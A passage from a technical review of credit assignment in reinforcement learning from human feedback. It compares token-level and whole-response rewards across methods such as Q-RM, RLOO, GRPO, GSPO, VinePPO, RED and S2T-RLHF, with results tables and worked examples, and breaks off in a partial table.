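Q-RM outperformed the whole-response reward by 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE. With PPO, it needed about a twelfth as many training samples as the whole-response reward to reach comparable accuracy on GSM8K. On MATH, it trained about 11 times as efficiently as a reward model trained on step-level labels, and reached 31.6% compared with 28.2%.

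The PPO settings may have exaggerated these gains. Chen and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9 for their PPO methods, instead of the usual 1. At 0.9, a reward at the end marker shrinks to 0.5% of its size 50 tokens earlier and to less than 0.003% at 100 tokens, so a whole-response reward would give the early steps of a solution almost no signal. Q-RM avoids this problem because it scores every token directly. The comparison with REINFORCE is probably fairer. RLOO, which compares several complete responses to the same prompt, reached 50.25 with a whole-response reward, and Q-RM with REINFORCE beat that by only 3 points.

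The gains were smaller on tasks closer to ordinary human feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Q-RM's length-adjusted win rate with REINFORCE was 27.07%, compared with 26.53% for the whole-response reward. With PPO, it was 26.05%, compared with 24.33% for the whole-response reward and 26.46% for the token rewards of Yang and colleagues. On a reading-comprehension task, Q-RM raised the average rating from 0.561 to 0.596 with PPO and from 0.581 to 0.592 with REINFORCE, but both gains were smaller than the reported standard errors, which were between 0.04 and 0.07.

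### Why a less accurate reward model can train a better policy

Q-RM trained the best policies on GSM8K although it was worse than its competitors at picking the better of two complete answers. It also came last in all four categories of RewardBench, a test of reward models. On safety, for example, it ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.8% for the whole-response model. Chen and colleagues argue that a whole-response model learns to rank answers but does not evaluate the individual tokens that reinforcement learning has to adjust.

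Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain without reference to tokens why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order in which the reward model ranks responses, while training speed depends on how far apart it scores the responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model might score gibberish far below every sensible answer and rank the sensible answers correctly, but give them almost equal scores. It would be perfectly accurate, yet a policy that never writes gibberish would learn very little from it. The researchers prove a lower bound on the time needed to improve the reward by a given amount. The bound rises as the variance of the scores across the policy's responses shrinks, and is ten times higher when the variance is 1,000 times smaller.

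The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, with a strong reward model in place of human judges. A reward model with perfect rankings but a variance of 0.111 improved the policy more slowly than models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63, which ranked 59 to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. In longer runs, however, policies trained on inaccurate models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

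Chen and colleagues cite this work but do not compare the variance of their reward models. Rescaling rewards over a whole batch also does not guarantee equal variance among responses to one prompt. Either explanation could therefore account for Q-RM's results.

More recent experiments found the same gap with judges that compare only whole responses. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to choose the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges supplied preferences for DPO training on freshly written stories, those that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating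 of 803 and later fell to 501, while the policy trained with the direct judge reached 961. A larger model supplied the ratings, and a smaller follow-up with a different model as evaluator was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result.

In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar benchmark scores, but one kept improving an 8-billion-parameter policy while the other made it collapse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models that were about equally good at picking the best of several responses. Under PPO, two of them soon led to worse policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap" and reports that its own benchmark predicts PPO results better than others do. The gap is common even without token scores, so the fact that Q-RM produced good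 policies despite its low accuracy is weak evidence that finer credit assignment was responsible.

### Finer credit or more information

Q-RM and the whole-response reward model started from the same 70-billion-parameter model and learned from the same pairs, so size cannot explain Q-RM's lead. The reward model's size may explain part of Q-RM's lead over DPO, which trained the small policy without a large model. When Chen and colleagues used 8 billion parameters for both the reward model and the policy, Q-RM still did better than the whole-response reward on GSM8K and MATH, though they recommend larger reward models.

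Q-RM and the whole-response model were also trained with different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring each token. A cleaner test would give the policy Q-RM's average score once, at the end marker, which would keep the reward model's information but remove the token-level credit. RTO's experiment of this kind is the best evidence that the placement of rewards matters. Chen and colleagues independently tested RTO's main idea, with mixed results. On mathematics, DPO's token rewards did 1.3 points better than a whole-response reward with PPO but 1.0 point worse with REINFORCE, and the pattern was the same on AlpacaEval 2. These runs left out RTO's additional whole-response score.

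*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) takes token rewards from an existing reward model that had learned to judge individual reasoning steps. It reports better results on mathematics and code than two methods that also reward every token but lack such step judgements. All three methods assign credit at the same level of detail, and the paper attributes the gain to what the scores measure.

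In January 2025, Yang and colleagues added results for general instructions to their paper, taken from follow-up work that also tested units larger than tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B and PPO, token-level rewards raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 45.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 36.6 to 49.3.

A 2026 successor, Nikulkov's *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found no such gain. It adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model whose score after each token should equal the expected final score. One penalizes the difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other penalizes the difference between each token's score and the next. The change in score when a token is added then estimates that token's advantage. When a model listed Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake and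 partly recovered afterwards.

On general preference data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way predicted the preferred response from the first half of each response 84.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on complete responses was 92.5%, almost the same as the ordinary model's. DPO's implicit rewards reached 79.8% on half-responses but only 84.4% on complete ones.

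Nikulkov then used the model in PPO both to score finished responses and as the starting point for the value network. In comparisons judged by a language model, the new policy won 33.7% of the time and the ordinary PPO policy won 34.3%, with the rest ties or verdicts that depended on the order of presentation. Better estimates for each token had made no measurable difference to quality, possibly because the ordinary value network took only 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. However, using one frozen model for both jobs reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%.

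Nikulkov also tested how well these scores locate errors in mathematical solutions, using a model trained only on labels for whether the final answer was correct. On the ProcessBench benchmark, the model scored 44.9 out of 100, slightly above the 43.2 of DPO's implicit rewards. A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, though it was also nine times as large.

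## Whether a whole-response reward is enough

Nikulkov's reward model was much better than an ordinary one at judging unfinished responses, but using it in PPO did not produce a better policy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) had already argued that chatbot training does not need estimates for unfinished responses. Several popular methods now give every token in a response the same credit. They can still learn which tokens matter by comparing responses, but they may need many.

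### One action per response

Ahmadian and colleagues start from two facts about the classical pipeline: the reward model scores only complete responses, and each token leads to exactly one new prefix. They conclude that training can treat the whole response as a single action. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient algorithms, is then sufficient. For each response it changes the model's parameters in the direction

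(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here R includes the KL penalty, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the response more likely. The baseline b, such as the average score so far, does not depend on the response. Since log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, every token in the response receives the same weight, R − b.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with a baseline, the average score of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the whole group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It also keeps PPO's clipping. Neither method needs a value network, one of the four models that PPO typically holds in memory.

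Suppose a batch contains each response in the two-token language once.

| Response | Reward | RLOO advantage of both tokens | GRPO advantage of both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | +1.33 | +1.41 |
| ab | 0 | −1.33 | −1.41 |
| ba | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both tokens of aa get the same credit, but ab also starts with a, and its negative advantage cancels aa's effect on the probability of that first token. The second tokens differ, so their updates don't cancel, and a becomes more likely after a. These changes match the true advantages of aa's two tokens under the uniform policy, which are 0 and +1.

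*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the update unbiased. GRPO introduces a bias when it divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, because a prompt whose responses score 1.00 and 1.01 then has as much influence as one whose responses score 0 and 2.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these approaches on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, using GPT-4 to judge each model's output against the dataset's own responses. These are the win rates in percent.

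| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, one baseline for all responses | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline for each prefix | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The second and third rows compare whole responses and tokens most directly. Learned baselines for individual prefixes did not help, and the simpler method without them scored 0.3 to 3.0 points higher. RLOO's large lead over PPO is less convincing. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so that PPO run may have gone wrong.

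The researchers also varied PPO's λ, which controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the value network. Reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1. They argue that noisy updates are a minor problem here because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

All these experiments used fairly short responses and gave the reward model's score only at the end. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not explore rewards for intermediate tokens. Their results are therefore evidence against using learned values for prefixes, but don't show whether token rewards like those of RTO or Q-RM could help.

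### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) defend whole-response scores even if each token has its own reward. Under their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, if a response's score equals the sum of its true token rewards, the score gives the same average update as the token rewards would, so nobody needs to know the token rewards.

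The proof starts from the exact update, which weights each token's direction ∇ log π(u | s) by its action value Q(s, u). The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so

Σ π(u | s) × ∇ log π(u | s) = ∇ Σ π(u | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

The average direction at any prefix is therefore zero, and multiplying it by a number that depends only on the prefix keeps it zero. Adding such a number to Q(s, u) doesn't change the average update.

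He and colleagues add the rewards that the earlier tokens have already earned. Q(s, u) covers the reward for u and everything expected after it, so the sum is the expected score of a complete response that begins with s and u. The score of the response that the policy actually wrote is one sample of that quantity. Using it as the weight for every token gives an unbiased estimate of the update:

Σ R(x, y) × ∇ log π(u | s), summed over the tokens of y

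The theorem also makes the ambiguity of token rewards less of a problem. In the two-token language, after the prefix a, the action values of both a and b are 2 lower in table B than in table A. This shift depends only on the prefix, so it doesn't affect the average update, and neither does any other shift that whole-response judgements leave undetermined.

The assumption that a response's score is the sum of its token rewards is mild in one sense, because any score can be written this way by giving the last token the whole score and every other token zero. It fails if the goal is to maximise the total reward but the judges compare average token rewards, as Q-RM assumes they do. The theorem also assumes that the reward model's scores are correct, and it applies to responses from the current policy.

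He and colleagues proposed an algorithm called TRePO, which samples extra completions from selected prefixes, but they did no experiments and left its evaluation to future work. They reprint earlier results in which PPO solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 3.2% for a version of DPO that kept collecting new data. They attribute the gap to PPO's more efficient use of token-level information, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the theorem.

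They also suspect that methods with token rewards succeed mainly by giving the policy more information, and that which tokens receive the rewards matters less. RTO's results suggest that placement does matter, since moving the same total reward to the end marker lowered its win rates. This is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem describes an average over unlimited responses and a real training run sees only a limited number.

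### An unbiased estimate can be noisy

If each token in a 100-token response receives an independent reward with variance 1 and has no effect on later rewards, then weighting a token by its own reward during training gives a weight with variance 1. Weighting it by the whole return, the sum of all 100 rewards, gives a variance of 100, of which 99 comes from rewards the token did not affect. Averaging over 99 responses would reduce that part of the variance to 1.

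The cancellation in the two-token language also depended on the batch containing each of the four possible responses once. Four random responses from the uniform policy do this only about 9% of the time. In other batches, the first token usually gets some undeserved credit or blame.

Baselines remove part of the noise. If the rewards in the 100-token example average 1 per token, the whole return is usually close to 100, and its mean square is 10,100. Subtracting the expected return reduces the mean square to 100. RLOO estimates the expected return from the other responses, which adds some noise back. With four responses per prompt, the variance is about 133. No single baseline for the prompt can reduce the variance below 100.

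A baseline that changes with the prefix can reduce the variance further. An exact value function accounts for the reward from earlier tokens, so at λ = 1 the variance falls from 100 at the first token to 1 at the last. At λ = 0, it also replaces the later rewards with their expected value, leaving a variance of 1 at every token. PPO trains a value network to approximate this function, but at λ = 0 the network's errors bias the updates.

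In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that value networks barely outperformed random guessing when comparing alternative next steps in a mathematics solution. VinePPO replaces the value network with extra samples. It estimates a prefix's value by generating K completions of it with the current policy and averaging their scores. The advantage of a token or step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, plus any immediate reward.

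This estimate is unbiased even when K is 1, but it can be very noisy. In the 100-token example, the first token's advantage has a variance of 200 with one completion from each prefix, twice the variance from using the whole return. With ten completions from each prefix, the variance falls to about 21. But generating them would take about 500 times as many tokens as the original response, enough for RLOO to sample about 500 more complete responses.

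VinePPO therefore estimates one advantage per reasoning step and gives it to every token in that step. With five equal steps, the extra text generated in the example falls to about 30 times the length of the response. This makes the credit coarser, since a wrong number and the correct words around it get the same advantage.

The researchers trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only how it estimated advantages. It consistently outperformed PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each round of training generally took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds and reached the other methods' best results up to 3.0 times faster. It also achieved higher test accuracy at a given training accuracy, so it generalized better from the training problems.

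VinePPO received only one reward per response, for a correct final answer. Its success supports whole-response rewards, but suggests that giving every token equal credit wastes some of the information in those rewards. This is compatible with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that learned values did not help with short chatbot answers, since they did not test accurate values on long solutions. Extra completions are easier to use in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, than in general conversation, where a learned reward model has to score each one and may make mistakes.

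### How much data whole-response feedback requires

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examine whether learning from total scores requires much more data than learning from a score for every step. They consider a learner that fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. Its errors can cancel out. It might overrate one step by 5 points and underrate another by 5, get every total in the data right, and then misjudge a new policy that takes only one of those steps.

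The obvious safeguard is to have data on every sequence that the new policy is likely to produce. One measure of this coverage is the largest ratio of a sequence's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of the 100 actions in a sequence, the ratio for that sequence is about 13,800.

Jia and colleagues prove that a smaller ratio is sufficient, namely the largest one for any single state and action. Many paths can pass through the same state. If the learner's errors varied between the paths leading into it, the errors afterwards could not cancel all of them, and some totals would be visibly wrong. Apart from a term for the number of candidate reward functions, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most proportional to

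H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps, C is the coverage ratio and n is the number of sequences in the data. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so total scores are no harder to learn from up to powers of H. Those powers may still be large in practice. Keeping this bound fixed while H grows from 1 to 100 takes a million times as much data, although Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could reduce this.

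The main benefit disappears when the steps are tokens. Each prefix contains its entire history, so only one path leads to it, and the ratio for the last token is the ratio for the whole response. In the earlier example, C is again about 13,800. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO. Both kinds of feedback still depend on the same ratio, but that ratio can be so large for token-level language models that the guarantee has little practical value.

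The bound for Bradley-Terry preferences has another large factor. If total rewards range from 0 to M, the bound grows as M × e^(2M), so raising M from 2 to 5 multiplies it by about 1,000. When one response is far better than another, judges almost always choose it, so it is hard to tell from their choices how large the difference is.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing the best policy, whereas action values can fail. Suppose one opening leads to a score of 2 or −1 with equal chance, and another always leads to 1.8. Summing the action values gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for the response that scores 2 and 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 for the one that scores 1.8, so the worse response ranks higher. Summing the advantages gives each response its score minus the same constant, so the best response still ranks first. This supports VinePPO's use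 of the difference between two values.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* gives separate bounds for the two kinds of reward model. The table shows how the total shortfall grows over K rounds of learning with responses of H tokens. It omits logarithmic terms, and the constant κ depends on the range of the rewards.

| | Whole-response reward model | Token-level reward model |
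|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's shortfall is at most about | κd√K | κdH^(3/2)√K |
| In the worst case, any algorithm's shortfall is at least about | d√K | dH√K |

Most of the large apparent advantage of whole-response rewards in these bounds comes from having fewer parameters to learn. The whole-response model has d weights, while the token-level model has d weights for each of H positions, or dH in total. If the whole-response model also had dH weights, the lower bounds would match and the upper bounds would differ only by a factor of √H.

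In the same paper's experiments, which used preference labels from GPT-4, the token-level model scored slightly higher than the whole-response model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 57.6% against 57.1% with Llama 2 7B, and 72.4% against 71.8% with Qwen2 7B. The token-level model led by about two points on school mathematics, but the whole-response model did better on a broad knowledge test.

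### The unit of the correction ratio

Stability also depends on how training corrects for changes in the policy, which is a separate choice from which tokens receive the reward. Training systems usually generate a large batch of responses, divide it into several parts and update the policy after each part. By the last update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

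Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward. They belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios of GRPO with one ratio for the whole response:

s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips this ratio, so it keeps or discards a response as a unit.

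Suppose a 100-token response has a negative advantage and one of its tokens has become three times as likely, while the probabilities of the others have not changed. GRPO gives that token three times the weight of the others, because clipping does not cap high ratios when the advantage is negative. GSPO gives every token a weight of 1.011. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so GSPO's results are not evidence against token-level rewards. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant that combines their whole-response ratio with a different advantage for each token.

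The researchers tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the subnetworks used for the same response changed, so the ratios between the new and old policies' token probabilities fluctuated sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers made the new policy use the same subnetworks as the old one. GSPO trained stably without this and did better on mathematics and programming for the same amount of computation, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The evidence is training curves for one model, with automatically checked answers.

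The theoretical argument is less convincing than these results. Zheng and colleagues object that GRPO bases each token's correction on a single sample, but GSPO's ratio is not an exact correction either. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 2.7 times as likely. GSPO takes the 100th root of 2.7 and uses a ratio of 1.01. This keeps the ratios in a manageable range but makes the correction less accurate.

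Token ratios can also work well when the policy has changed very little. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that an objective with token ratios is a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective. If 100 tokens each become 0.1% more likely, adding up the changes gives a whole-response ratio of 1.1, close to the true 1.105. If each becomes 1% more likely, the sum gives 2.0, while the true ratio is 2.7.

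GSPO's success may also come mainly from its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same Qwen model with and without weighting by the whole-response ratio, keeping the whole-response clipping both times. The learning curves mostly overlapped. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes GRPO's instability to extreme token ratios, and reduces their influence by taking a geometric mean over tokens.

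Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, compared the theoretical guarantees of these methods for tasks with a single reply.

| Method | Advantage | Correction ratio | Guaranteed to reach the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Per token | Per token | Yes, with a perfect value network |
| RLOO | Per response | None | Yes, without discounting |
| GRPO | Per response | Per token | No |
| GSPO | Per response | Per response | Only without dividing by the standard deviation |

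GRPO's problem is related to the proof by He and colleagues. GRPO uses the expected score at the prompt as its baseline, but the expected score at later prefixes is different. The resulting error depends only on the prefix, so it would cancel in the average update under REINFORCE. Clipping affects only some next tokens, so the error no longer cancels.

### What developers use

Methods that assign one advantage per response have become common, especially for tasks with checkable answers. Zheng and colleagues report that the Qwen team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn a series of tasks, uses GSPO as its only reinforcement learning algorithm at every stage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes whole-response REINFORCE as simple and scalable, but says that credit assignment within long responses is an active research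 problem.

Some newer methods use units between the token and the whole response. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines token ratios with whole-response ratios. It argues that GSPO obscures differences between tokens and often needs clipping so strict that learning is slow. *HISPO* (2026) divides a response into segments according to how uncertain the model is and gives each segment its own ratio.

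For agents that act over several turns, Hu and colleagues treat each complete turn as one action and update the last turn first, so that earlier turns can adapt to the improved later ones. With Qwen3-14B, their method outperformed existing algorithms on two tool-use benchmarks by 43 to 55% in relative terms, without rewards for individual tokens. It also avoided the collapses they saw in some of the other methods' training runs. Starting with the last turn worked better than the other update orders they tested, so the order seems to matter as well as the use of whole turns.

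## Spreading one score over sentences and tokens

GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same credit, which can be correct on average but noisy. A developer with a whole-response reward model can instead divide its score among the parts of each finished response. This usually requires no further training of the reward model, unlike methods that learn token scores directly from preferences. Many of these methods rest on the assumption that a finer division makes learning easier. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that dividing the score too finely can make training less stable, because the score is a noisy estimate of a single verdict on the whole response.

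### Attention weights

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces attention-based credit (ABC), which divides the reward model's score among tokens in proportion to attention weights the model already computes. The model's last layer uses these weights, which are positive and sum to 1, to combine information from the tokens when calculating the score. If a response scores 2 and a token has 10% of the attention, that token's reward is 0.2. Every token's reward has the same sign as the total, so a factual error in a highly rated answer also earns a positive reward.

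The table shows the average reward during training with PPO. "Equal shares" divides the score evenly among the tokens.

| Task | One reward at the end | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens achieves most of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered. When the researchers forced longer film reviews, of up to 160 tokens, many runs with one reward at the end failed, while runs with equal shares or ABC stayed stable. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving some of the reward earlier, as RTO's results also suggested.

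Chan and colleagues also prove that ABC is a form of reward shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof treats the final score as a function of the prefix, but this holds only if the policy always completes a given prefix the same way. With sampled responses, the shares still add up to the original score, but ABC can change PPO's updates. When computing a token's advantage, PPO ignores earlier rewards because the token normally could not have affected them. Under ABC, a token can affect earlier rewards, because each is a share of the final score, which depends on later tokens.

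In the two-token language, splitting the score equally gives each token of aa a reward of 1 and each token of ab a reward of 0. When the first token is a, choosing a again therefore seems to be worth one point instead of two. With β = 1 and a perfect value network, PPO would learn to make that choice 73.1% of the time instead of 88.1%.

### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the reward model on every prefix and give each token the change in score that it causes:

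reward for token u = R(prefix with u added) − R(prefix before u)

In one example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the response begins with "Yes". That word receives the largest reward because it answers the question. The token rewards add up to the score of the response minus the score of the prompt alone.

Each of these rewards depends only on the text so far, so RED avoids ABC's problem with later tokens. Like the shaping version of RTO, RED is true potential-based shaping, with the reward model's score for unfinished text as the potential. It can help an imperfect value network if those scores indicate how well a response is likely to end. Ordinary reward model training does not guarantee this, as Rashid and colleagues showed for half-written summaries.

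The results vary between tasks. On a set of ranked chatbot answers, GPT-4 preferred the responses of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to those of the fine-tuned model it started from 59.5% of the time when it was trained with RED, 33.5% with ordinary PPO and 28.5% with ABC. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3 8B, the figures were 78.5% for both RED and ABC and 79.0% for ordinary PPO.

RED also raised RLOO's average reward on the chatbot data from −0.08 to 0.25. RLOO, as Ahmadian and colleagues define it, uses only each response's total reward. RED lowers this total by the same constant for every response to a prompt, so RED should have no effect on RLOO. Either this version of RLOO used the individual token rewards or the gain was due to chance.

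In one experiment, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, RED did better than a single reward at the end. But this random noise averages out over many responses, and a reward model's consistent errors in scoring certain phrases would not.

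### Shapley values

*SCAR* (2025) divides the score among the pieces of a text using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing joint earnings according to each member's contribution. Each piece's share is the average amount it raises the score when added, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces.

Suppose a reward model scores a two-sentence answer 3, the first sentence alone 1, and both the second sentence alone and an empty answer 0. The first sentence adds 1 point if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 2. The second sentence adds 0 or 2 points, so its share is 1. RED considers only the order in which the sentences appear, so it would give the first sentence 1 point and the second 2.

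Shapley values have a clearer justification than attention weights, but they take a lot of computation. The number of combinations doubles with each added piece of text, reaching 1,024 for ten pieces, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Many combinations are also fragments that were not in the reward model's training data. In tests by Chen and colleagues, each training step took 27.0 seconds with SCAR, 13.2 with ABC and 11.7 with ordinary PPO.

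### Reward-model gradients

ABC, RED and SCAR all estimate how much a token contributed to the score. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, instead estimate whether making the token more or less likely would improve the score. Their method, DATC, calculates the gradient of the score with respect to each input token, which gives an estimate of how the score would change if another token took its place. It combines these estimates with the policy's probabilities p to give the chosen token u a credit of

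d = [p(u) C(u) − Σ p(v)² C(v)] / σ

The sum runs over the vocabulary. C(v) is the estimated score with token v in this position, minus the policy's average, and σ is a scale based on how much scores vary across responses to the prompt.

Suppose one of two possible tokens is estimated to score 2 points more than the other, and σ = 1. If the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the better token receives a credit of 0.5. If the policy already gives the better token a probability of 0.99, its credit is only 0.0004. DATC therefore assigns most of the credit to positions where the choice of token affects the score and the policy does not yet strongly favor one token.

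GRPO supplies the advantage A for the whole response. DATC multiplies it by a weight for each token that increases with A × d, so tokens with a high d get more reinforcement in good responses and those with a low d get more suppression in bad ones. The weights average 1 and stay between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments. The researchers trained four models on general instructions, with these percentage win rates:

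| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

DATC's scores are averages over three random seeds. Its gains on the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the variation between seeds, but its gains on the base version are much larger. DATC took 5.7 to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO.

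Hu and colleagues also ran the shuffling test that was missing from the work on weighted DPO, assigning the same weights to random tokens within each response. The Qwen base model's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%. Unequal weights therefore helped only when they were on the right tokens.

RED reached only 13.2% in the same comparison, possibly because GRPO has no value network to compensate for unreliable prefix scores. In a separate test, seven people voted for the best of four answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, RED 4 and P2T (another gradient-based method) 18.

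### Why finer credit can amplify noise

The placement of weights matters because concentrating them on a few tokens can make the update much noisier. Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose weights average 1, and each token contributes independent noise to the update. The variance of the total noise is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 100 if all the weights are equal, 125 if half the tokens have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, and 1,000 if ten tokens have a weight of 10 each and the rest have zero.

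If those ten tokens were the only ones that affected the verdict, the useful part of the update would also become ten times larger, and the signal-to-noise ratio would improve by a factor of about 3.2. If the method picked the ten tokens at random, the useful part would stay the same on average, and the ratio would worsen by the same factor. Limiting the weights reduces both the potential gain and damage.

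Chen and colleagues conclude that credit should be assigned to the units people use to judge text. A reader can usually say whether a sentence makes a correct claim or refuses a request appropriately, but a single token often means little by itself. Their method, S2T-RLHF (sentence-to-token RLHF), therefore divides the score among sentences first, then makes a limited adjustment to individual tokens.

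### How S2T-RLHF divides the score

For each sentence, S2T-RLHF creates up to three altered copies of the response, each with one word of that sentence deleted, preferably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The reward model scores each copy, and the language model computes the sentence's new embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression then fits an influence vector that predicts changes in the score from changes in the embedding. A longer vector means the score is more sensitive to the sentence.

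A formula based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how to divide joint gains, turns these vectors into shares. Write v₁, v₂, … for the influence vectors. The method looks for positive coefficients b₁, b₂, … that satisfy

uᵢ × bᵢ = 1 for every sentence i, where uᵢ = Σ bⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Sentence i receives a share of the response's score equal to uᵢ divided by the sum of all the u values. If the vectors are at right angles, the shares are proportional to their lengths. For example, if a response scores 2 and has two such vectors, of lengths 3 and 1, its sentences receive 1.5 and 0.5.

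These shares measure the score's sensitivity to each sentence more than the sentence's quality. If deleting words from one sentence lowers the score and deleting words from another raises it by the same amount, both sentences can receive the same positive share. The estimates are also rough, because three deletions give little information about a vector with thousands of components.

A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It has no token labels and learns alongside the policy. In practice, S2T-RLHF uses these shares to adjust the advantage A of the whole response:

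advantage of a token = A × [(1 − m) + m × limited weight]

The weight is the token's share relative to the average token's, and m controls how far credit can depart from an equal split. For example, if m is 0.5 and the weights range from 0.5 to 2, each token's advantage is between 0.75 and 1.5 times A.

This limit should keep the noise under control, but the multiplier is never negative, so all tokens in a response still move in the same direction. The researchers argue in a theoretical appendix that this shared direction is a source of instability and that dividing the reward reduces the instability, but in the version they tested, only the sizes of the updates vary.

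### Comparing sentences with tokens

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with PPO, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data. The sentence-only version divides each sentence's share of the score equally among its tokens. The token-only version gives every sentence an equal share and then weights the tokens. The combined version is the full S2T-RLHF method.

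The table gives averages over three random seeds for the first 1,000 training steps (early) and steps 5,000 to 6,000 (late). "Change in objective" is the average change in PPO's objective between successive measurements.

| Version | KL, early | KL, late | Change in objective, early | Change in objective, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | 0.00405 | 0.00523 | 0.01134 | 0.01106 |
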